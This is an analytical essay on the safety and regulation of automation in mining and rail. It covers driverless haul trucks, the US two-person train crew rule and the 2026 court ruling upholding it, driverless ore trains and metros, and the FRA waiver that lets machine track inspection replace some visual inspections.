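At Escondida, a Chilean copper mine run by BHP, the union and the company disagree about whether anyone is still at risk. According to a report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the union said a driverless truck hit a shovel on August 25 and another had overturned a week earlier. The union's leader, Patricio Tapia, said workers still maintain roads and do other jobs in the area. BHP replied that it had trained more than 4,800 workers and had "totally eliminated" people's exposure when material is moved in the pit. It said that one of the two incidents happened in March and that nobody was exposed in the shovel collision.

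BHP and the union could both be partly right. BHP may keep people away while trucks are being loaded, and road crews may still meet the trucks elsewhere. The union, which has gone on strike over contracts, has a reason to press the company, and BHP has a reason to reassure its investors. A record of how many hours people spend inside the trucks' operating area would help settle the argument.

None of these incidents killed anyone. *AHS and Safety*, a promotional article by Komatsu, which makes driverless trucks, claims "zero injuries related to autonomous haul trucks since 2008". That can't be true of the whole industry, because the water cart's driver was injured, but Komatsu may have meant only its own trucks.

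One mine's record without deaths is encouraging, but it can't show much about the risk of death. Suppose ordinary haul trucks kill one person every ten million hours. Jimblebar's driverless trucks ran for about half a million hours during the study, so one would expect no deaths even if they were as dangerous as ordinary trucks. In July 2026 a worker died when a light vehicle and a haul truck collided at Peak Downs, a Queensland coal mine. Resources Safety & Health Queensland's *Fatal accident involving light vehicle at coal mine* (2026) does not identify the truck as driverless, so the death isn't evidence against automation, but it does show that collisions between haul trucks and smaller vehicles can be fatal.

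Drivers still die in mine truck crashes that would have killed nobody in the cab if the trucks had been driverless. MSHA's *Fatality Alert* (2026) describes an American miner who died on July 6, 2026, when the haul truck he was driving hit another one. In Western Australia in 2018, a driver died after losing control of a loaded truck on a ramp, according to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 267*.

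### Who does the driver's work now?

Besides driving, the drivers noticed rain, warned each other by radio about slippery corners, and refuelled their trucks. Other people now do some of this work, and some of it has disappeared.

Controllers took over much of the judgement. They watch the fleet, deal with stopped trucks, and sometimes tip a load by remote control when a truck can't finish the job. The change didn't always remove the old mistakes. At Jimblebar, truck drivers had sometimes tipped ore into the crusher when its light was red, and controllers did the same remotely.

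Automation has also created new jobs. Pascoe (2023), in *From truck driver to systems engineer*, interviewed 25 workers at a Western Australian mine, who described building virtual mine models, clearing objects the trucks had detected, and calling trucks into the loading area. Mines also need more specialists in software, sensors and networks. Some of the new work is in the pit, close to the trucks.

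In earlier research by Pascoe, a controller who looked after about 25 trucks with one builder's help called the work "relentless". Another researcher saw controllers go up to six hours without a break, sometimes because nobody could replace them. This is worrying because controllers are supposed to notice trouble that no driver is there to see. In 2019, a trainee at Wilpinjong, a coal mine in New South Wales, was supervising three partly automated bulldozers. While the trainee was busy with a fault on one, another reversed into an excavator and kept pushing for about 14 seconds. The excavator's operator was unhurt. The cameras had shown the danger, but only in a small panel at the side of the trainee's screen.

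Companies generally told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that automation had caused no redundancies. At one Chilean mine, though, managers interviewed more than 200 employees for jobs in the new system and accepted 80. The others may have kept their old jobs or found different ones, but a promise of no redundancies doesn't guarantee a driver one of the new jobs.

### Whose risk went down?

Removing drivers can make a mine safer overall while making it more dangerous for the people who remain. Suppose a mine has 100 truck drivers, each with a 2 in 10,000 chance of dying at work each year, and 50 other workers in the pit, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance. Expected deaths are 0.025 a year. If the mine removes the drivers, and confusion about what the trucks will do doubles the risk to each of the 50 remaining workers, expected deaths still fall by 60 percent, to 0.01 a year.

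These numbers are invented, and the real risk to the remaining workers may well have fallen, since driverless trucks don't get tired or forget to give way. But this is hard to know because the public figures don't separate these workers from the drivers. A mine could pass the Western Australian code's equivalence test on its overall record even if its water-cart drivers were at greater risk than before.

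It would be wrong to keep 100 drivers in danger to spare 50 other people a smaller increase in danger. But the mine as a whole would be much safer and more productive, and it would owe the workers whose risk went up a share of that gain. The same test should therefore apply to each group that still works near the trucks, as well as to the whole mine.

Putting drivers back in trucks would be a poor way to meet that test, because it would again endanger one group to protect another. The incidents suggest more direct remedies. Mines can mark every new intersection on the ground before releasing it to the trucks, and require a controller to confirm that a truck is suspended before anyone approaches it. They can also give controllers fewer trucks and regular breaks. Manufacturers are now automating water carts too, which would protect people like the driver hurt at Jimblebar, but technicians would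 still have to walk up to stopped trucks.

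## Must a train carry a crew?

Western Australian mines could take drivers out of haul trucks because no law there required a driver. In the United States, a federal regulation has required most trains to carry at least two crew members since June 2024. Both must travel with the train, although one may be outside the locomotive cab.

The railroads that fought this rule mostly wanted to run trains with one person aboard rather than none. But the dispute also matters for driverless trains because it made each side explain what a train's crew is for.

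### What the engineer and the conductor do

The locomotive engineer drives the train. The conductor is in charge of the crew, manages the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with unusual problems such as mechanical faults, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC versus Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). If a train stops unexpectedly in a remote area, the conductor usually climbs down and walks along it to find out why. Crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s as technology took over some of the work.

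*Positive train control* is the latest such technology. Congress ordered railroads to install it in 2008, after a commuter train in Los Angeles passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. A computer on the locomotive tracks the train's position and speed, receives the limits ahead by radio, and works out how much distance the train needs to stop. If the engineer doesn't slow down in time, the computer gives a warning and then applies the brakes. It is designed to prevent four kinds of accident:

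- collisions between trains
- derailments caused by speeding
- trains entering a section of track where people are working
- trains running through a switch that someone left in the wrong position.

The system doesn't drive the train, and it can't set a hand brake or repair a broken coupling. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railroad safety, counted eight of a conductor's safety functions that the system doesn't perform. The system also sometimes breaks down or fails to start properly at the beginning of a trip.

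One of the conductor's traditional jobs is to watch the signals and speak up if the engineer misses one. Positive train control now does much of that on the lines that have it, and it isn't subject to fatigue. The conductor is now more useful for work outside the cab and in emergencies, so the strongest case for a second person is what that person can do after a train has stopped.

### Lac-Mégantic

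On the night of July 5, 2013, Thomas Harding, the only crew member, parked a train of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and went to a hotel. He had set too few hand brakes to hold the train, and he had tested them while the locomotive's air brakes were still holding, so the test couldn't reveal the problem. He left a locomotive running to keep the air brakes on.

Later that night the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters put out the fire and shut the engine down, and air slowly leaked from the brakes. The train rolled downhill into the town, derailed and exploded. The disaster killed 47 people and forced 2,000 to leave their homes.

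Prosecutors charged Harding and two others, a traffic controller and a manager, with criminal negligence causing death. A jury acquitted all three in January 2018. Harding then pleaded guilty to a lesser federal offence over the brakes and received a six-month conditional sentence, which he served outside prison. Several of the railway's former managers also pleaded guilty to federal offences and paid fines.

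The disaster began the American campaign for two-person crews, but Canada's investigators could not conclude that having a one-person crew contributed to the accident. A second person might have set more brakes or objected to the test, or might have followed the same bad practice and gone to the hotel too.

Positive train control probably wouldn't have helped either, since the lead locomotive was shut down and the air brakes had lost their pressure. A properly tested set of hand brakes would have held the train, whoever applied them. A rule about securing parked trains therefore addresses the cause more directly than a rule about crew size.

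### Proposed, withdrawn and revived

In August 2013, a month after the disaster, the FRA asked an advisory committee whether crew size affects safety. While the committee worked, a train of crude oil hit a derailed grain train at Casselton, North Dakota. The crew's quick action helped keep the fire from getting worse. One train had a crew of two and the other a crew of three, so the accident shows what several people can do after a crash, but not that a larger crew prevents one. The committee's working group had reached no agreement by its April 2014 deadline.

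The FRA proposed a two-person rule anyway in 2016. It relied mainly on the two accidents and six research reports, and it admitted that it had no reliable statistics on whether one-person crews were safer or less safe than larger ones.

In 2019, under the first Trump administration, the FRA withdrew the proposal. It now described the link between the two accidents and crew size as "tangential at best", and said that a railroad with a good emergency plan could have responded to the Casselton fire with one person on the train. It also argued that a crew rule would hinder automation, which could reduce human error. The FRA also tried to stop states from making their own crew-size rules.

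That last step led the federal appeals court for the western states to vacate, or cancel, the withdrawal in 2021. The court reasoned that by barring every state from requiring two people, the FRA had in effect adopted a national one-person rule without the data to support it. The same lack of data had made it hard for the agency to justify requiring a second person.

The FRA proposed a new rule in 2022 and received about 13,500 comments, more than 98.5 percent of them in favor. It issued the final rule in April 2024.

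### The rule and its exceptions

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) sets two people as the default but lets railroads use one in many cases. What a railroad has to do depends on its size and on whether the train carries the more dangerous kinds of hazardous material:

| Railroad that wants a one-person crew | Ordinary freight | Specified hazardous materials |
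|---|---|---|
| One of the largest railroads | Needs FRA approval | Needs FRA approval |
| Smaller railroad that had already used one-person crews for two years when the rule took effect | Notifies the FRA | Notifies the FRA if those crews had carried such materials for two years; otherwise needs approval |
| Smaller railroad starting now | Notifies the FRA | Needs FRA approval |

The rule doesn't cover certain tourist and passenger trains, and it has separate provisions for work trains and for locomotives running without cars.

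A small railroad that gives notice must also keep in regular contact with its lone crew member and have a plan for accidents and blocked road crossings. Its locomotive needs an *alerter*, a device that sounds an alarm if the engineer stops touching the controls, then brakes the train if nobody responds. Federal standards set the alerter's interval at about two minutes for a train moving at less than 20 miles per hour. A train at 19 miles per hour covers roughly 0.6 miles in that time, whereas a conductor who saw the engineer collapse could brake much sooner.

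A railroad that needs approval must send the FRA a petition that covers 15 topics and includes a risk assessment. The public has 60 days to comment, and the FRA normally decides within 120 days of receiving the petition. It grants the petition only if the one-person operation would be "as safe or safer" than a two-person one. This is an equivalence test like those for mining equipment and truck warning lights. Under the 2022 proposal, the operation only had to be "consistent with railroad safety", and the FRA said the new wording gave a clearer baseline.

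The baseline is clear in principle, but nobody has measured it, and the FRA's figures show how hard that would be. In 2022 American railroads had 1.34 accidents caused by human factors per million train miles. If a railroad ran a million train miles a year with one-person crews, and this raised its accident rate by 20 percent, it would have about 1.6 such accidents a year instead of 1.3. It would need roughly 120 million train miles, or 120 years, to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing that increase from bad luck. Comparing rates of disasters on the scale of Lac-Mégantic would take far longer because they are so rare.

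A railroad therefore can't pass the test with accident statistics alone. It has to list what the second person does and show that something else does each job at least as well. This requirement is reasonable, but whether a railroad meets it depends heavily on the FRA's judgement. The railroads told the court that the test was "virtually impossible to satisfy in practice". They hadn't proved this, but the FRA's lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that the agency expected two-person crews to remain the general rule.

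### Two judges to one

Six railroads and two trade associations challenged the rule, and the country's largest railroad union joined the case to defend it. On August 11, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule, two to one. Judge Robin Rosenbaum, writing for the majority, found that the FRA had given at least four reasonable grounds for it.

1. **Longer trains and more human error.** Some freight trains are now nearly three miles long, which makes them harder to handle. The rate of accidents caused by human factors rose by more than 40 percent between 2013 and 2022. The FRA thought this was a bad time to remove somebody who could set hand brakes and catch mistakes.
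2. **Research on crews.** The six reports described how engineers and conductors share mental work, watch for each other's errors and cope with fatigue.
3. **New technology.** Railroads had only recently finished installing positive train control, and it still failed at times.
4. **Experience.** Workers and others described accidents that a second person had prevented. One former engineer said the horn and bell had failed to get a small child off the track, so the conductor ran out onto the nose of the locomotive and warned the child in time. Other people described conductors who helped a sick colleague or cleared a crossing for an ambulance.

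The railroads mainly replied that none of this was data. Rosenbaum answered that the law doesn't require an agency to have statistics before it acts, especially when its job is to prevent rare disasters. She quoted an earlier opinion by Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice: "An agency need not suffer the flood before building the levee." If the FRA had to wait for statistical certainty, a substantial number of one-person trains would have to crash first.

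This is a good argument for letting a regulator act early, but it is less help in deciding which way the regulator should act. Someone who thought automation would prevent accidents could use the same reasoning to argue for requiring it before the statistics were available. Early action also needs a plausible account of how the harm would happen and how the rule would prevent it, which the third judge thought the FRA had failed to give.

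In her dissent, Judge Elizabeth Branch argued that almost nothing had changed since 2019. The FRA relied on the same six reports it had found insufficient that year. Its evidence that trains were getting longer came from a study published in May 2019, using data that ended in 2017. Its concern about new technology went back to a 2009 report. The accident rate had risen, but the FRA never connected the rise to crew size or identified a single accident that happened because a train had one person aboard instead of two.

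The majority replied that the 2019 decision no longer counted as a policy, since a court had vacated it, so the FRA didn't need to give a special explanation for departing from it. Branch pointed out that the FRA itself had said it was changing its position. Her view seems more natural, because vacating a decision removes its legal force but doesn't make its reasoning wrong, and the earlier court had objected mainly to the FRA's attempt to override the states. An agency may still give the same reports more weight the second time, as the FRA said it had done, but the FRA would have been more convincing if it had explained what it misread in 2019.

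Branch also objected to the FRA's cost estimate. The FRA estimated that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years, almost all of it for paperwork and alerters. It left out the wages of conductors whom railroads might otherwise take off trains, on the grounds that a railroad could avoid that cost by getting approval for one-person crews. Branch called this absurd, since a railroad has to keep paying the second person while it waits for approval, and permanently if the FRA refuses.

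The majority noted that labor costs, after exceptions, made up only about $2 million of the FRA's 2016 estimate of $27.7 million. Leaving them out of the later estimate therefore explained less than a tenth of the drop. The majority also held that the railroad safety law, unlike some environmental laws, doesn't require the FRA to weigh costs.

That may be right as law, but Branch was more convincing about what the rule costs. If the FRA expects most trains to keep two people, it can't also assume that railroads will easily avoid paying for them. The FRA also put no dollar value on the accidents that the rule might prevent. Its $6.6 million figure therefore leaves out what are probably the largest cost and the largest benefit.

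The judges had to decide whether the FRA acted reasonably, so their ruling doesn't establish that two people are safer than one. Reasonableness is a much easier standard to meet, and the large railroads made the rule even easier to defend by leaving their broadest challenge to the FRA's reasoning out of their opening brief. FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA’s two-person rail crew rule*, whose headline reverses the result, reports that the union called the decision "a major victory for railroad safety" and that the trade associations were considering their options.

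### What the evidence supports

The record strongly supports the claim that a second person can do useful things a lone engineer can't. At a blocked crossing, one person has to stay with the controls while another walks back to separate the cars. The FRA also argues that one person can't properly secure a train with hand brakes, because the regulations require a check that the hand brakes hold after the air brakes are released. That check went wrong at Lac-Mégantic.

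It is less clear that the second person has to ride on the train. Walking the length of a three-mile train takes about an hour, so a conductor in a pickup truck might reach the last car sooner than one in the locomotive. The large railroads proposed such ground-based conductors. The idea could work where a road follows the track and each conductor covers only a few trains. It would work badly in a mountain canyon in winter, or when three trains break down at once. A ground-based conductor also can't take over the brakes if the engineer has a heart attack.

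There is very little evidence either way on whether two-person crews have fewer accidents. The rising accident rate is weak evidence because all the largest railroads ran their main-line trains with at least two people throughout the dispute, so most of the additional accidents must have happened to trains that already had a second person. One could equally take the rise as a reason not to remove a safeguard from railroads under strain or as a sign that the safeguard wasn't working very well.

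The rate may also overstate the problem. Longer trains carry the same freight in fewer train miles, so accidents per train mile can rise even if accidents per ton of freight don't. But the FRA understated the rise in certain main-track accidents from 28 in 2013 to as many as 77 in a later year, calling it a 75 percent increase when it was 175 percent.

The railroads' preferred statistic has the same weakness as the FRA's. FreightWaves' *AAR slams “hypocrisy” as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included* quotes Ian Jefferies, head of the Association of American Railroads, as saying that 2025 was the safest year in the industry's history on several measures. But the large railroads were still using two-person crews in 2025, so that record can't show that one person would be enough. Jefferies's list covers derailments, employee injuries, and accidents caused by equipment or track, but not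 accidents caused by human error, the kind a second person would be most likely to prevent.

The alerter has the clearest safety case of anything in the rule. The only type of accident that the FRA specifically expected to become less likely was a runaway after a lone engineer collapses on a locomotive with no alerter to stop it. Installing an alerter addresses most of that risk without a second person.

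The workers' stories deserve more weight than the railroads gave them by calling them anecdotes, because successful rescues seldom appear in accident data. But the people who wrote to the FRA to support the rule, many of whom had jobs at stake, had no reason to describe trips on which a conductor distracted the engineer or twisted an ankle walking beside the train at night. A log of every time one crew member corrected the other or left the cab to deal with a problem would be better evidence, and the FRA could collect it without waiting for crashes.

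Judging by the record, the rule seems a defensible precaution for long trains and dangerous cargo, but weakly supported for short, slow trains carrying gravel. The exceptions roughly follow this distinction, although they depend more on company size than on train length.

### A train with nobody aboard

A driverless freight train falls below the two-person minimum. The approval process is for railroads that want to cut the crew from two people to one, so a railroad that wanted nobody aboard would probably need a waiver or a new rule.

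The rule's exemption for trains "controlled by a remote control operator" may offer a way around this. American railroads use remote control mainly in yards, where a worker on the ground moves a locomotive with a radio transmitter. A railroad might argue that someone watching a self-driving train from an office 500 miles away is also a remote control operator. The argument resembles MSHA's view that a remote operator "attends" a haul truck, but it is weaker. The software would control the train most of the time, and a reading that let any railroad run trains with no one aboard would defeat a rule meant to keep people on them.

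Removing the last person also changes the safety argument. Cutting the crew from two to one removes a helper and a second pair of eyes. If the remaining engineer goes too, nobody can set a hand brake or look at a smoking wheel until help arrives, but the main source of human error is also gone. The train no longer needs an alerter because there is no engineer to collapse, text or fall asleep. A driverless train could in principle be safer than a train with a lone engineer, even if that train is less safe than one with two people, so a regulator shouldn't assume that each person removed makes the train a little more dangerous.

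### Congress and the two-person requirement

An agency can undo a regulation it wrote, as the events of 2019 showed, so the unions and their allies want Congress to put the requirement in a statute. The Railway Safety Act, a bill that followed the 2023 derailment of a train carrying hazardous chemicals at East Palestine, Ohio, would require two-person crews on freight trains, as well as stronger inspections and better trackside detectors.

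On May 21, 2026, the House transportation committee voted 54 to 11 to add the Act to a five-year transport bill. AMPO's *Amendment Tracker BUILD America 250 Act* (2026) lists Troy Nehls, a Texas Republican, as the amendment's sponsor, alongside members of both parties. President Trump had endorsed the Act that week, although his first administration had withdrawn the crew-size proposal. The committee then approved the whole bill 62 to 2 (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2026). According to Roll Call's *Surface transportation bill approved by House committee* (2026), the rail provision could reduce support for the bill on the House floor.

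The requirement had not become law by early December 2026. Congress ran out of time to pass a long-term transport bill and extended the existing law until December 11 (APTA, *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension*, 2026). On December 2, supporters of more transport funding were still talking about another extension and an "eventual" long-term bill (Wood, *Division J Coalition Urges Congress to Restore Guaranteed Transportation Funding*, 2026). The Act seems unlikely to pass as part of an extension, because in July Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs one of the Senate committees responsible for the bill, was leaning against attaching the rail measure to one (Ogozalek and Marquette, *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language*, 2026). For now, the 2024 regulation is the only federal rule that requires a second person.

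Jefferies complained that the same House bill creates a national framework for driverless trucks while it locks "yesterday's operating models" into railroad law. He has a point, because trucks compete with trains for freight and share the road with everyone else. If a crew requirement makes rail more expensive and pushes cargo onto highways, additional road accidents could offset some of the safety gained on the railroad. But the comparison doesn't show that trains need no crew, because a train that breaks down can block road crossings along three miles of track, and a truck can't.

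A statute would also stay in force after the evidence behind it was out of date. The 2024 rule lets a railroad try to show that one person is enough. If Congress requires two people without a similar option, a railroad with a better system would have to persuade Congress instead of the FRA. A statute that set a default crew size and required the FRA to review it every few years would protect crews from a sudden reversal without making the number permanent.

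### Ore trains and metros without drivers

Rio Tinto runs driverless trains in the Pilbara, the iron ore region where it also uses driverless trucks. The trains are about 2.4 kilometres long, roughly as long as a big American freight train, and carry ore from the mines to the coast while controllers monitor them from Perth. Australia's national rail safety regulator approved them in May 2018, and they made their first driverless delivery in July. Australian rail law is goal-based and sets no crew size. It requires an operator to be accredited and to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable, so Rio Tinto had to convince the regulator that it could manage the risks of running trains without drivers.

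The setting made this easier because Rio Tinto controls the track and the trains, few people live near the line, and nearly all of the freight is iron ore, which doesn't burn or poison anyone if it spills. The company also upgraded the public road crossings and put cameras there and on its locomotives. Automation removed the danger of drivers travelling about 1.5 million kilometres a year by road to change shifts mid-journey.

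In May 2024 one of the driverless trains ran into stationary wagons and derailed, though nobody was hurt. A driver might not have prevented this, since a loaded ore train can take well over a kilometre to stop and a driver may not see parked wagons from that far away. But a control system should track every wagon's position, so the collision points to a failure in the information or procedures meant to replace a driver's view of the track.

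A crewed train had a more spectacular accident in the same region. In November 2018 the only driver of a BHP ore train stopped because of a brake problem and climbed down to deal with it. About an hour later the train's electronic brakes released automatically, and 268 loaded wagons rolled 92 kilometres without him before controllers deliberately derailed them. As at Lac-Mégantic, a lone driver was relying on brakes that didn't stay on. The accident supports both the FRA's worry about one person securing a heavy train and the case for building brakes that hold until somebody releases them.

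City metros went driverless even earlier. Kobe in Japan opened a driverless line in 1981, and Vancouver followed in 1985. Passengers in many cities now ride trains with no staff aboard. The FRA's crew rule doesn't apply to a metro that is separate from the national rail network, so Honolulu could open a driverless line in 2023 without asking for an exception.

A metro train full of passengers can run without staff when a gravel train can't, mostly because its track is better protected. Metros run in tunnels, on viaducts or behind fences, and many have platform doors that open only when a train is there. Paris installed such doors at the stations on its oldest metro line before converting it to driverless operation. The doors kept people off the track, which removed much of the need for a driver to keep a lookout. If a train stops, controllers can speak to the passengers, and staff can usually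 reach them within minutes.

In 2019 a driverless metro train in Yokohama set off in the wrong direction and hit the buffers at the end of the line, injuring more than a dozen people. A broken wire had kept the command to change direction from reaching the motors. An attendant might have hit the emergency brake, but would have had very little time to notice and react, because the train travelled only about 25 metres. Making the train check that its motors had received the command would be a more reliable fix.

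Trains on London's Docklands Light Railway drive themselves, but each carries an attendant who operates the doors, helps passengers and can drive if the system fails. Because watching the computer isn't the attendant's main job, the work avoids much of the boredom that makes people poor supervisors.

### Which differences justify different rules?

The three kinds of railway differ in ways that bear directly on what a crew member would do:

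| | American main-line freight | Pilbara ore trains | Driverless metros |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on or near the track | Many road crossings, often in towns | Few crossings, few residents | Barriers keep almost everyone out |
| Worst cargo to spill | Toxic gas, crude oil | Iron ore | None, but passengers are aboard |
| Control of track and trains | Railroads often share lines | One company | Usually one operator |
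| Time for staff to reach a stopped train | Minutes to hours | Often hours | Usually minutes |

The case for a crew is strongest where a stopped train endangers others and nobody else can get there quickly. Help can take hours to reach a Pilbara train, but the delay usually costs Rio Tinto only money. The same delay could kill people if the train were leaking chlorine beside a school or blocking the only road to a hospital.

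Length and tradition are poor reasons to treat American trains differently from Australian ones, since the Australian ore trains are about as long. But driverless freight was acceptable in the Pilbara largely because the land is so empty, so a railroad can't cite it as proof that driverless freight is safe in Ohio.

A better rule would specify the result the crew is meant to achieve. It could require a qualified person to reach any stopped train within a set time, shorter for hazardous cargo and for lines with many crossings. It could also require parking brakes that hold without air pressure, and a way for firefighters to learn immediately what each car contains. A railroad could meet such a rule with a conductor on board, staff in trucks along the line, or eventually machines. A private line carrying ore across the Nevada desert might meet it with nobody aboard. A train taking chlorine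 through Chicago probably couldn't yet, and it should keep its second crew member until its operator shows that it can.

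## Can a machine do a track inspection that the law gives to a person?

A train's crew often can't stop in time for a broken track, so railroads have to find faults before the train arrives. On most busy American main lines, a qualified person must inspect the track by eye twice a week. In spring 2026, two of the largest railroads, Union Pacific and BNSF, cut this to once a week on some lines. The FRA had agreed to allow this if a machine also measured the track every month.

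The twice-weekly requirement, section 213.233 of the federal track regulations, is a performance rule. Once a week is enough on slower track that carries no passengers and less than 10 million gross tons a year. Instead of walking, the inspector can drive along the rails in a truck fitted with extra wheels. Stephens (2025) notes in *AAR seeks FRA permission to scale back visual track inspections* that an inspector can also look at one track from the track beside it, though someone must travel over each track at least every two weeks. The alternative to a machine inspection is therefore sometimes a person looking from a moving truck rather than walking the track carefully.

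### What each one finds

*Automated track inspection* measures the track with sensors on a rail vehicle. The FRA's waiver covers machines that measure track geometry:

- gauge, the distance between the rails
- alignment, whether the rails run straight or curve smoothly
- profile, the dips and humps along each rail
- crosslevel, the difference in height between the two rails
- warp, how quickly that difference changes along the track.

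Leffler explains in *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests* that the sensors can ride on an ordinary freight train and measure the rails under its weight. This is an advantage because rails that look fine on an empty track may spread apart under a heavy wheel.

An inspector looks for cracked joints, rotten ties, missing fasteners, blocked drains and damaged switches. Two CSX inspectors described the machine's limits in a World Socialist Web Site article that strongly opposes the cuts, *US railroad CSX plans to reduce human track inspections following government waiver* (2026). One said the measurements were useful but couldn't show the cause of a defect, such as shifting ballast (the stone under the track), and that the machine can't stop to investigate or repair anything. The Association of American Railroads (2025) partly agrees, writing that people are best at judging vegetation,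 turnouts, and frogs, the pieces that let wheels cross another rail.

BMWED, the track workers' union, says that geometry machines can detect only 26 percent of track defects and that only a human can detect the other 74 percent. SMART-TD, which represents train crews, says the machines miss 73 percent of defect *types*, which may not equal 73 percent of defects because some types may be more common than others. Both figures apply only to geometry machines. Cameras can photograph ties and fasteners, and the FRA invites railroads to submit such data, although it doesn't count toward the waiver's limits.

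Geometry machines and inspectors tend to miss different things, which is a good reason to use both rather than replace one with the other. For example, an extra measurement of gauge won't find a cracked joint.

### Trials, refusals and lawsuits

Replacing some visual inspections with measurements is an old idea. The Long Island Rail Road has a waiver from the 1970s that lets it combine weekly visual inspections with quarterly runs of a staffed geometry car. In 2018, the FRA began approving test programs for freight railroads that combined unstaffed machines with different frequencies of visual inspection. The D.C. Circuit (2019), a federal appeals court, rejected a challenge to BNSF's program, and in January 2021 the FRA gave BNSF a waiver to cover more routes.

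But in 2022 the FRA refused Norfolk Southern a similar waiver. It also ended the remaining test programs and wouldn't let BNSF expand its automated inspections. According to Trains' *Federal court orders FRA to allow BNSF Railway to expand track inspection*, the agency's reason was that deals with individual railroads would bypass an advisory committee working on a recommendation for the whole industry.

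BNSF sued and won twice. In *BNSF Railway v. FRA* (2023), the Fifth Circuit found that the FRA had not adequately explained its refusal and told it to decide again. The FRA refused again that June. Judge Smith (2024) held that the new decision was also arbitrary and reversed it. By then the FRA's original reason no longer held, because the committee's working group had closed in March 2024 without agreement after 11 meetings.

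According to a letter from the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2023), the court had called BNSF's program a success partly because "the number of employees on the track decreased". That decrease is a success if it puts fewer people in danger without causing more missed defects, but a union could see it as lost jobs and fewer inspections.

In October 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) took a different approach and proposed requiring railroads to use geometry machines. In *Track Geometry Measurement System (TGMS) Inspections* (2024), the agency praised the machines for detecting small changes quickly and accurately, but said they were not a substitute for visual inspection. After the change of presidential administration, the railroads asked for a waiver instead. A group of senators (Cantwell, Kim and colleagues, 2025) urged the FRA to refuse the waiver and finish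 the 2024 rule.

### What the railroads asked for and what they got

On December 5, 2025, the Federal Railroad Administration (2025) granted a five-year waiver that any railroad can use, but on stricter terms than the industry wanted:

| | Railroads' request | FRA's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Travel over each track | Once a month | Every two weeks, as before |
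| Machine inspection | Monthly | Monthly |
| Serious geometry defects | Fix within 48 hours | Protect trains upon notification |
| Other geometry defects | Fix within 72 hours | Protect trains within 24 hours |
| If a defect rate is too high | Return to normal inspections after two months | Return to normal inspections from the next inspection week |

To protect trains, a railroad can lower the speed limit before it makes the repair.

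The difference between once a week and twice a month matters most for faults that appear suddenly. Suppose a joint cracks at a random moment on a line with 40 trains a day, and the next inspector notices it. With evenly spaced inspections twice a week, an average of about 70 trains will cross the crack before the inspector finds it. Weekly inspection raises that to 140, and the twice-a-month schedule the railroads requested would have raised it to about 300. A monthly geometry run doesn't reduce these numbers unless the crack also moves the rails.

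A railroad must also keep its geometry defects at or below 2.0 per 100 miles tested. A geometry defect is a fault that makes the track unfit for its speed class. Freight trains may run at 60 miles per hour on class 4 track, 40 on class 3 and 25 on class 2. If the gauge on a class 4 track meets only the class 2 standard, the track has dropped two classes and the fault is a *multiclass drop defect*. The limit for these defects is 0.1 per 100 miles.

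The limits are easier to meet when a railroad puts more track in each group. According to BMWED, Union Pacific divided about 2,200 miles of track into ten groups. If a machine covers an average group once and finds one serious defect, the rate is about 0.45 per 100 miles, and the group fails. BMWED's *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (2026) reports that CSX put its roughly 4,500 miles into one group. That group could have four serious defects in one pass, all on the same stretch, and still meet the limit. But if it fails, every line in it must return to twice-weekly inspection.

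A bigger weakness of these limits as a safeguard is that both measure only geometry, while the waiver also reduces inspections for everything else. If ties rot and joints crack unnoticed because people inspect half as often, neither rate will rise until the damage moves the rails. The railroads must also report derailments and the defects their inspectors find, which could reveal the problem, but worse numbers there don't automatically restore the inspections.

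### When the clock starts

The deadlines for protecting trains start when a person whom the railroad has trained and qualified reviews and validates the data, not when the machine measures the fault. Suppose a machine records dangerously wide gauge on Monday morning and the reviewer validates the data on Wednesday afternoon. The railroad must protect trains from a serious defect on Wednesday, and from an ordinary one by Thursday afternoon. An inspector who found the same fault on site would have to act immediately. The FRA requires the review to happen "promptly", without an unreasonable delay that might raise the risk, but sets no number of hours.

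The reviewer has a legitimate job because a gap in the rail at a frog can register as wide gauge, and a person reading the chart can recognise the error. Every reading counts as a defect unless the reviewer rejects it, and someone must then check each defect on site. For geometry, the waiver has in effect replaced part of a performance rule with a decision rule, since a person now decides whether the machine's measurements are real.

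However, the reviewer works for a company that benefits from rejections, because each one lowers the defect rate. The FRA can run its own geometry cars over the same track and compare the results. Whether a flaw counts as a defect also depends on the track's speed class, so a railroad could slow its trains just before a test to avoid recording defects, then speed them up again afterwards. The waiver forbids this and requires a speed restriction to stay until the railroad has repaired the track.

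A simple improvement would be to slow trains automatically after any reading that suggests a serious defect, and let the reviewer lift the restriction. The methane monitor similarly cuts the power without a manager's approval. False alarms would cause delays. CSX officials said that inspectors sent to verify machine-found defects couldn't find 33 percent of them, though some of those may have been real faults that showed only under a train's weight. The machines found one serious defect in 26,730 miles of testing that April, so the delays might be tolerable, unless that count left out many false readings that reviewers had already discarded.

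### Two hundred to one, or one to sixteen

Supporters of automated inspection often cite how many more defects machines find. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2023) reported that machines found 4.54 problems per 100 miles and visual inspection found 0.1. Another version of the comparison uses 0.01 for visual inspection, which raises the machines' advantage from about 45 to 1 to about 450 to 1. The railroads' association says that BNSF's machines found 200 geometry defects for every one found by visual inspection. The Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure's *Automated track inspection goes national*, which favors the technology, reports that machines found more than 10 times as many defects in some pilot programs.

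The machine's side of the comparison is plausible. The Federal Railroad Administration (2024) reported that its own geometry cars found 8,452 exceptions in 188,146 miles between January and November 2024, or about 4.5 per 100 miles. If those exceptions are comparable to the waiver's defects, average track would exceed the 2.0 limit.

The figure for people is much less informative, because it seems to leave out most of what they find. CSX's inspectors found 252 defects in 56,989 miles in April 2026, or 0.44 per 100 miles, which is 44 times the lower figure for visual inspection. None of the 252 was a geometry defect, the kind the machine was built to measure, so a comparison restricted to geometry would leave them all out.

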